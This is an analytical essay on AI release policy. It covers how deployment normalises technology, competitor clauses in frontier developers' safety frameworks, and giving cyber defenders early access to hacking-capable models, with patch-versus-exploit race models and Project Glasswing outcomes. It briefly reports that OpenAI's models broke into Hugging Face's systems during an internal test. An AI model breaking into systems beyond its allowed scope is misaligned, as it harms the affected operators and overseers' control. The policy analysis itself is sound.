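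Researchers could answer many of the technical questions in a closed test by putting the agents on an isolated network, giving them play money and seeing whether they copy themselves or cheat one another. Only an open market can show whether strangers will pay an agent enough to keep it running. That is useful to know, but researchers could learn much of it from a single agent that has a spending limit and a human owner and cannot copy itself.

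The two projects differ most in who could have stopped them. Andon can shut down its agents immediately, and its landlords, banks and model suppliers also have some power over it. Because Andon is the legal employer, a mistreated worker at the shop has a company to sue. No government had to approve an AI manager beforehand, but the authorities in San Francisco and Stockholm could find the premises and the people responsible. Wen can stop the agents that run on his own services, but he can't recall copies of the code. Whether anyone else could stop those copies depends on what they need to run. Buterin pointed out that the agents relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company could cut them off, although this wouldn't work on an agent that ran on open weights.

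## How building a system makes its use normal

Andon Labs defended its AI-run shop by saying that such a future was coming regardless. Critics online replied that people who do not want a future rarely try to be the first to build it. They argued that if the company disliked the prospect, it could have built something it did want or supported people campaigning for regulation.

This does not settle the question of Andon's motives, since a company can dread a technology and still want to study it early. The more serious objection is that a developer who builds a system because they expect it to come anyway helps bring it about, and makes it harder for everyone else to refuse. Drago's complaint that talk of inevitability excuses the people who are accelerating the technology depends on this point, because they would need no excuse if their work made no difference.

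Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI managers become common if a certain company stays out of the business, and an 80% chance if it enters. The inevitability argument holds only if those two numbers are nearly equal. Nobody can check this by waiting to see what happens, because if the company enters and AI managers become common, both the company and its critics will think they were right. The difference is presumably tiny for a single shop, but it could be large for a leading AI developer, whose products reach a large public and whose rivals watch it closely.

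*Normalisation* is the process by which building or using a system makes its use accepted, expected or hard to reverse. It can happen through public attitudes, the law, competition between developers, and the safety standards developers set for themselves. The kind and quality of evidence differ for each.

### Attitudes after the fact

The best evidence that people view things more favorably merely because they have happened comes from the psychologist Kristin Laurin. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that each compared opinions just before and just after an expected change took effect.

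In the first, she used Facebook advertisements to recruit people for a survey in San Francisco, which was about to ban the sale of plastic water bottles. People who took the survey on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably than people who took it on the Tuesday before.

The second study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, and later answered the same questions a second time. Those who answered the second time after the law took effect said they had done less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first reported. Those who answered just before it took effect did not change their estimates. The smokers who changed their estimates seem to have revised their accounts of the past so that the ban would feel like less of a loss.

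In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Attitudes seemed to improve because the presidency felt more real.

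The gaps between surveys were short. Hardly anyone can have learned much about a bottle ban in a week, so the change in opinion is unlikely to be a response to evidence. But the short gaps also mean that the studies cannot show whether the effect lasts. The studies also concern official decisions that people could not escape, and Laurin's earlier work had found that people rationalise what they feel stuck with. People who dislike chatbots can often ignore them, but someone whose employer installs an AI manager is in a position more like that of the Ontario smokers.

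Two of the three changes were restrictions, so the studies are hard to use only as an argument against early release. If people come to accept whatever is in force, they will accept a rule about AI as readily as a product, and the effect will favor whichever comes first. *Environmental determinants of infectious and chronic disease prevention behaviours*, a review of research on preventive health, likewise describes studies linking stronger smoke-free rules with growing support for them, especially over time.

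The effect also varies in strength. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less. *Brexit and Trump* tested a broader theory, that people have a psychological need to defend the existing order. Its two studies found little consistent evidence that fear, a dislike of uncertainty, or a wish for control led people to do so. This weakens one explanation of Laurin's results more than the results themselves.

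People's beliefs about what others accept may change faster than their own opinions. A commentary on social norms, *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*, observes that the same-sex marriage decision quickly increased the public's perception that the norm favoured gay marriage. An AI launch could have a similar effect. A hospital director who dislikes automated triage may still buy it if she thinks every other hospital has. But the commentary mainly argues that norms can also break down quickly after a striking event, so a norm that forms in a month may not be very secure.

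### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, launched its commercial driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, reports that support for autonomous vehicles there rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%.

Opinion was more lukewarm in a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit describes. In that poll, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Support may not have fallen, because the Chronicle offered a middle answer. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) found that worries about driving, privacy and jobs persisted. Nationally, Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 56% of American adults said they were unlikely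 to try a self-driving taxi.

Institutions adapted too. The City of San Francisco welcomed autonomous vehicles to Market Street, its main downtown route, and the city's airport approved Waymo's passenger service in January 2026, after a pilot that began in September 2025.

The polls fit normalisation and also fit, equally well, the explanation that people tried the cars and found them good. In GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), 30% of supporters said their reason was that the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. Only 12% said that they were "the way of the future", which is roughly the inevitability argument. This is some evidence of informed acceptance, but not strong evidence, because people who are rationalising also give respectable reasons.

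The starting date also matters, because in 2023 the rival company Cruise had been involved in several notorious incidents. California suspended its permits that October, and the remaining robotaxis may have become more popular partly because the worst-regarded ones were gone. The suspension also limits what the example can show about early release, since robotaxis became ordinary in a state that had the power to take them off the road and had used it.

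### What would distinguish normalisation from informed acceptance

*Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) surveyed 5,053 people about real drugs and hypothetical ones with corresponding properties. If people judged drugs only by their properties, a real drug and its hypothetical counterpart should get the same support. Instead, support for the legality of the median legal drug was about 39 points higher than for its counterpart. For illegal drugs, support was about 13 points lower than for their counterparts. When randomly chosen respondents received information about harms, the legal drugs' advantage shrank by about 18 points, or nearly half, perhaps because familiarity had led people to overlook those harms.

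Researchers could test whether building an AI system makes its use seem normal. They could ask half of a sample about an AI service that already operates in their city, and the other half about an invented service with the same error rate, price and use of personal data. Equal support would suggest that people accept the real service for its properties. If the real service got much more support, and the difference shrank when both groups read about the real service's failures, that would be good evidence of normalisation.

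People can also have sensible reasons to prefer what exists. A family that sold its car after robotaxis arrived would be worse off if the city banned them, but not if a hypothetical service never launched. To account for this, the survey could include a question about whether a service should expand to another city, where nobody relies on it yet.

The timing of changes in approval would also help distinguish normalisation from learning. If researchers repeated Laurin's design around the launch of an AI service, a jump in approval within days would point to normalisation, while a slow rise among people who had used the service, following its safety record, would point to learning. The most telling result might come after an accident, because informed support should fall when the safety record gets worse. If it did not fall, it would be hard to argue that the support was informed.

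### Growing too big to ban

A company can make a product hard to refuse even if public opinion about it barely changes, as long as enough people would be angry to lose it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title as the term for businesses whose plans depend significantly on changing the law. These companies often start in a legal grey area, grow quickly, and then call on their users for political support.

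Barry and Pollman's main example is Uber, which entered cities where taxi rules made its legality doubtful. A 2016 draft of their article describes how Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. This made political sense because each new rider might complain if the service disappeared. When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait under his plan and led users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

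Virginia gave in faster. When its motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber hired lobbyists and sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and a few weeks later the state granted a temporary permit.

The strategy does not always work. Several countries resisted Uber, the internet television company Aereo went bankrupt after losing in court, and the group ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a failed ballot measure to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. Barry and Pollman are nonetheless cautiously optimistic about the practice, because some of the laws that these companies attack protect a small, organised group and disadvantage everyone else, and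 a company with many satisfied users can represent the rest of the public. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that the practice also offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

That is a serious argument for releasing a product before the law has caught up. Taxi regulators who had seen only the existing cabs might never have discovered how much people wanted an alternative. But Barry and Pollman identify cases where popularity is a poor guide to whether a legal change is good. In one example, a town votes to relax pollution limits on a river that flows on to other cities, whose residents have no vote. In other cases, people have too little information to know what they are giving up. Both problems apply to AI. A model's users can value it highly while its misuse harms people in other countries, and few of those users can judge how likely it is to help someone build a weapon.

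The comparison with Uber is imperfect because most AI developers have not had to break a law to release a model. They are more often concerned with rules that a legislature has yet to write. Growth can help them with these too, because the longer a government waits, the more offices, schools and software firms will object to a strict rule.

A company's growth may also shape the rules that pass. New Jersey's law allowing the carmaker Tesla to sell directly to customers covered only makers of emission-free cars that held a state licence before 2014, which essentially meant Tesla. It also limited the company to four dealerships. An AI developer that is already indispensable could similarly obtain rules that legalise what it does and keep out later competitors. Both the developer and the government could then describe the industry as regulated.

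### ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude

Competitors can respond to a release much faster than voters or legislators can. The usual example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had given outsiders only limited access to it. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023.

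Google already had the capability, as the inevitability argument predicts. But Google had chosen not to offer it widely, and hurried to do so after OpenAI went first. OpenAI's release therefore very probably affected when the public got Google's technology, which weakens the argument.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in the same year. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023. By then, it says, the gap between the model and publicly available systems had narrowed.

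On one reading, this sacrifice achieved little. The public got a capable chatbot a few months later anyway, and OpenAI, not Anthropic, gained the users, revenue and influence that came with being first. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals might conclude it should never do this again.

On the other reading, the restraint worked for as long as anyone could have expected. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, Google and others might have begun their rush then, so waiting gave everyone perhaps another half a year before it began. ChatGPT did set off such a rush, which makes it more plausible that an earlier Claude would have too.

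We can't know what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in 2022, but two details narrow the plausible answers. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT. If it had released GPT-4 first, rivals would probably have reacted in much the same way during 2023, so ChatGPT may have brought their releases forward by months rather than years. The New York Times also reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had wanted to launch a chatbot quickly because they feared that competitors would release theirs first. An unreleased model can therefore add to the pressure to release if rivals know or suspect that it exists and don't trust its developer to keep waiting.

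The second reading seems a little better supported, because the first relies on a standard that nobody should have expected Anthropic's decision to meet. One company's restraint could delay the arrival of chatbots but not prevent it, and half a year is long compared with the four-month lag between closed and open-weight models.

### When a rival's release lowers the standard

Developers' own safety rules allow them to react to competitors' releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out its rules for severe risks. Normally, the company does not deploy a model with High capability, meaning one that crosses a certain threshold of danger, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements".

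To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, but it is stricter than a plain promise to match the competition. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

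Anthropic has gone further in making its plans depend on others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

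Under its current policy, Anthropic promises delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. Such a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would come with dramatically faster AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
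- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

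Anthropic offers the best defence of these clauses. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The promise to match competitors' protections is also close to a public offer to wait if the others do. However, the offer requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company can stop it from applying. A company that promises restraint only while it leads also tells its rivals that the restraint will end if they catch up.

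A simple example shows how such clauses could weaken safeguards step by step, even if every developer follows its own rules.

1. A careless developer releases a model that blocks 60 of every 100 dangerous requests.
2. A more careful developer had required its own model to block 95. It reasons that attackers can already use the careless developer's model, so it lowers its requirement to 80 and releases, remaining more protective than its rival.
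3. Another careful developer had also required 95. It now finds two comparable models on the market, neither of which meets that standard, and releases at 75.

When the careless developer prepares a more dangerous model, blocking 60 of every 100 requests looks closer to normal than it did before. Each developer has compared itself only with what was already available, including what the others had released by the same reasoning, and nobody has decided that blocking 75 is safe enough.

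A limit on the risk each release adds will not necessarily stop risk from accumulating. Suppose that every developer refuses any release that would raise the risk of a serious attack by more than 5%, and that each new release raises it by 4%. Every release passes, but the risk is about 12% higher than at the start after three releases and 48% higher after ten. Marginal risk has this weakness as a standard whenever the baseline includes earlier releases that developers justified in the same way. The remedy is to also measure risk against its level on a fixed date.

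Ordinary risk management is less exposed to this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order, in which an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable and only later judges whether the risk it has found is within that limit. The paper also warns more generally that emerging practices for frontier AI may undermine established frameworks. A clause that revises the limit because a competitor has exceeded it seems a fair example of this, although in some industries a regulator would stop the competitor first.

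Anthropic has added some protections that would make a slide in standards easier to see, though they would not necessarily stop it. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of proceeding, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers.

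There is more evidence that the clauses allow standards to fall than that standards have fallen. Anthropic's policy says that the situation it fears, a careful developer pausing while others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen". Standards have sometimes risen instead. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI added stronger monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classified a model as reaching the company's Critical level for hacking for the first time and said that this required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy also commits the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at similar cost.

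The law can set minimum standards that a developer must meet even if it follows a rival in relaxing voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

### Exposure can also create demand for rules

Americans became more worried about AI after ChatGPT was released, which suggests that people don't simply get used to whatever companies release. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

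These results are the strongest reply to the claim about normalisation, and they support OpenAI's old argument that release helps bring about regulation. They don't quite contradict Laurin's findings. She studied single changes that took effect on one day, whereas AI keeps changing, and people who are used to last year's chatbot may still be alarmed by next year's agent. People can also use a product daily and want it regulated, as they do with cars. Their poll answers may have little effect on a legislature, particularly if few of them base their vote on the issue. Still, anyone who argues that release makes people docile has to explain why half the country remained uneasy.

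The American government also became more interested in oversight after seeing what the models could do. The Trump administration had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day and resisted new rules, but in June 2026 it set up a voluntary system for examining some models before release. Mondaq (2026) attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

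OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since urged governments to act urgently, citing the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. It calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, and for government help in pacing the most advanced work. Companies usually propose rules they can accept, so a cynic might recall Tesla's law in New Jersey. But requirements to test and secure models would bind OpenAI too, and governments don't have to adopt its draft.

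However, neither of these episodes required a release to the general public. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected partners, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Officials reacted to evidence of a dangerous capability from tests, limited trials and an accident. ChatGPT is a better example of public release creating demand for rules, because millions of people formed an opinion of it by using it. A developer can often alert a government to a particular danger by showing officials the model privately. It has a better case for release if it wants to alert the public, but it should then expect to increase both the number of people who want rules and the number who would resent losing the product.

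### A hard case: identifying autonomous agents

Ball's proposal to give every AI agent a permanent identifier is a hard case for the objection, because it would make agents easier to govern by making them easier to accept. Suppliers and banks would have less reason to turn away an agent they could trace. The effect would be stronger for ownerless agents, since the scheme would give them a recognised place in the economy before anyone had decided they should have one.

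Objecting to everything that helps normalise a technology would mean opposing the scheme for identifying AI agents, which seems wrong if the agents will appear anyway. Without identifiers, the police would have nobody to trace, and honest businesses couldn't tell a law-abiding agent from a fraudulent one. But the scheme could increase the number of agents. If identifiers halved the harm done by the average agent but tripled the number of agents, total harm would rise by half. The benefits might triple, so the scheme could still be worthwhile, but a government would want to estimate both the reduction in harm per agent and the increase in agents before agreeing to it.

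The case also shows that a system can become accepted without becoming irreversible, although "normalisation" covers both. Identifiers would make agents more accepted but also easier to stop, whereas an open-weight model can be unpopular and still impossible to withdraw. A government worried mainly about losing control should prefer a popular system it can switch off to an obscure one it can't.

If a law required identifiers before banks and shops began dealing with agents, the public would get used to the requirement and the agents together, as Ontario's smokers got used to the ban. If agents spread first, the companies that profited from anonymous ones could mobilise their customers against the change. Legislators could also start with agents that have a human owner, give ownerless ones no legal standing for now, and make the arrangement expire after a few years unless they renewed it.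 An expiry date would make it easier to refuse renewal, but refusing would still be hard, because many businesses might by then depend on their agents and could write to their representatives as quickly as Uber's riders wrote to City Hall.

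## Giving defenders access before the public

A developer can give a model to the people who protect systems, such as software makers and hospital security teams, before releasing it to the public. The benefit of this *defender-first access* can outlast the developer's lead over its rivals, because the flaws defenders fix stay fixed even after a careless rival releases its own model.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

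Security researchers already do something similar with individual software flaws. They usually tell the company that makes the program and keep the flaw private while the company writes a *patch*, or correction. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, which is to publish the flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch is ready sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch is released, so that people have time to install it.

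Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this deadline in *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software company decides when to patch it. Immediate publication would expose the flaw to attackers before a patch existed, while permanent secrecy would let the company put off writing one. The best deadline gives the company enough time to finish the patch but still makes it hurry.

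Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions for this to work:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The company can patch the flaw before somebody else rediscovers it.
- Attackers take so long to turn a published patch into an attack that most users install it first.

AI weakens all three. Attackers are more likely to know about a flaw already, because anyone with a capable model can search the same program cheaply. In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says another firm, Wiz, found it independently. Both firms helped get it fixed, but a criminal could have been searching too.

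When flaws are easier to find, it is also harder to patch one before someone else finds it. Models can write patches, but somebody still has to check that a patch doesn't break the program, and users have to install it. Landolt and colleagues use a figure of about 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector.

Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Working out an attack from a patch used to take days or weeks, but Landolt and colleagues report that it now takes hours. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from published fixes.

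### A race between the patch and the attack

Keeping one flaw secret no longer gives defenders much of a head start, so Landolt and colleagues ask whether early access to the AI model could. They treat release as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The developer moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Zero weeks means immediate public release. The developer can also embargo the model, keeping it from both sides.

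A defender and an attacker then race over each flaw in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users patch about 11% of machines a week, so protecting them all takes another nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can then strike every week, doing less damage as more machines get the patch. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw.

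A player's AI model determines its probability of completing a step in a given week, and the average time in weeks is 1 divided by that probability. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing one. An attacker using this model needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender using it needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, with shipping taking one week.

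The same calculation for other models gives the following averages, leaving out the attacker's shortcut through the patch:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

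Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes defenders faster, but attackers gain more if they switch too. The patch comes out before the exploit if only defenders have the newer model.

The full game gives a similar result. As both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides have to run to stay in the same place. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. They conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters, not the level they share.

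Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's extra steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-4o the defender still ships a patch first. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose a little more than threefold. A future model that improved mainly at patching might therefore help defenders even if everyone had it. Their tests support this, since the defender's skill at writing and testing patches affected the results more than any other skill.

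### Language models in place of experts

Nobody has measured these weekly probabilities directly. Landolt and colleagues estimated them with a version of the Delphi method, which combines the judgements of a panel of experts, but they used a language model, GPT-5.1, instead of people. It played five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, it estimated how often each step would succeed, using results from tests of attack and defence and documentation for the models under assessment. GPT-5.1 was not one of those models.

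The researchers then checked whether the panel's disagreements could change the developer's best choice. For each of four model upgrades, they drew 150 sets of probabilities around the panel's estimates and solved the game for each set. Giving defenders early access was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade. This share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview, where the best early-access period was 24 weeks in a game with two flaws.

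These percentages understate the uncertainty. One language model played all five roles, so they probably share many of its mistakes. The draws also vary only the models' skills, while the developer's cost of waiting stays fixed at 0.05 a week, on a scale where a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw counts as 1. The researchers chose that value from a range in which an intermediate window was best in a trial version of the game. For Mythos Preview, some early access was best at every cost they examined, so the evidence for having a window is stronger than the evidence for any particular length.

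An embargo is also very unlikely to be the best option under these rules, because the developer loses as much as it would from an early-access window lasting the entire game, while defenders have only the older model.

Some of the game's simplifications leave out practical problems. A single defender looks after every machine, so the game doesn't account for hospitals or small businesses still waiting for access. In the game, attackers also cannot steal the new model or get an equally good one from a rival before the window closes, but 168 days is longer than the roughly four months that open-weight models have recently taken to match public closed ones. The game has at most three flaws, and the best window for the Mythos upgrade doubles from 12 to 24 weeks when the number of flaws rises from one to two. Mythos Preview has found thousands of flaws, so the 168-day figure should not be used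 as a timetable.

The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this overstates the defender's strength without changing which policy is best. The defender also never puts off work, so the game leaves out Arora and colleagues' main reason for a deadline. If companies patch faster when they know the date of public release, announcing a firm date could make a short window more useful.

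### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey allows for an attacker who finds another route to the capability. In his Proposition 5, early access succeeds if a defender puts protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before public release. Suppose that defenders take 1/μ years on average to deploy protection, attackers take 1/λ years to find a substitute, and the window lasts τ years. If both waits follow the exponential distribution he uses elsewhere, the chance of success is

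μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before the window closes.

If deployment takes three months on average (μ = 4 a year) and λ has Commey's baseline value of 0.95, a 30-day window succeeds about 27% of the time and a three-month window about 57%. Even an endless window would succeed only 81% of the time, because the attacker sometimes finds a substitute first.

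With a 30-day window, preventing attackers from ever finding a substitute would raise the chance only from 27% to 28%, while halving the average deployment time to six weeks would raise it to 47%. In a window that short, a developer can do more good by helping its partners install fixes than by guarding the model more closely.

A long window can also be nearly useless. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time and an endless one does no better. He therefore suggests tying public release to milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship them. But waiting for defenders reduces the pressure on them to finish, which is the problem Arora and colleagues' deadline was meant to solve.

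The formula describes one typical defender and assumes that the fixes work and that no recipient leaks the model. If a thousand defenders each had a 57% chance of being protected in time, about 430 of them would not be.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the best-known attempt to give defenders access first on 7 April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

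The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that it did not yet have the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

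A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Anthropic said these were now "robust enough for a general release". Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to lift some of its safeguards.

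The launch partners therefore had the new class of model for at least 63 days before the public, and the organisations that joined in June had it for at most seven. At the deployment and substitution rates assumed above, the chance of success is about 46% for a 63-day window and 7% for a seven-day one. Both figures are based on the window closing on 9 June, when the public got a model whose safeguards were supposed to block hacking. But after that date, partners still had an advantage over any attacker who could not get round the safeguards. In October Anthropic made this arrangement more permanent, with three levels of access for approved security professionals.

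### What Mozilla and the volunteers fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the best evidence that early access can work. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's report that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. But no human team could have found so many so quickly.

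Progress has been much slower in the open-source projects to which Anthropic itself reports flaws. Anyone can read and reuse the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's figures for 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings and gave details of 7,349 in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Most of the other entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in the eight weeks since VulnCheck's previous review.

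The two results are compatible because they cover different work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 in the ledger. The ledger probably also misses some open-source fixes, since Anthropic says maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Many of the 4,866 reports are also recent, so maintainers have had little time to respond.

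Open-source maintainers are still struggling. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. In October the company said that it could not check its findings fast enough. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to people who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity.

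Mozilla could assign its engineers to fix its code, while volunteers have to make sense of strangers' reports in their spare time. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's explanation is that they were mostly fixing their own code. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the result suggests that many defenders need people who can make repairs more than they need the best model a few weeks early.

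VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. The low number is hard to interpret, though, because it would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers found them.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI mostly gives defenders more permissive models rather than earlier access. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group on 7 May 2026, two weeks after it released the general model, GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It announced Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, the same month. The specialised model was also more capable. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that an updated version turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on one test, compared with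 about 26% for GPT-5.5.

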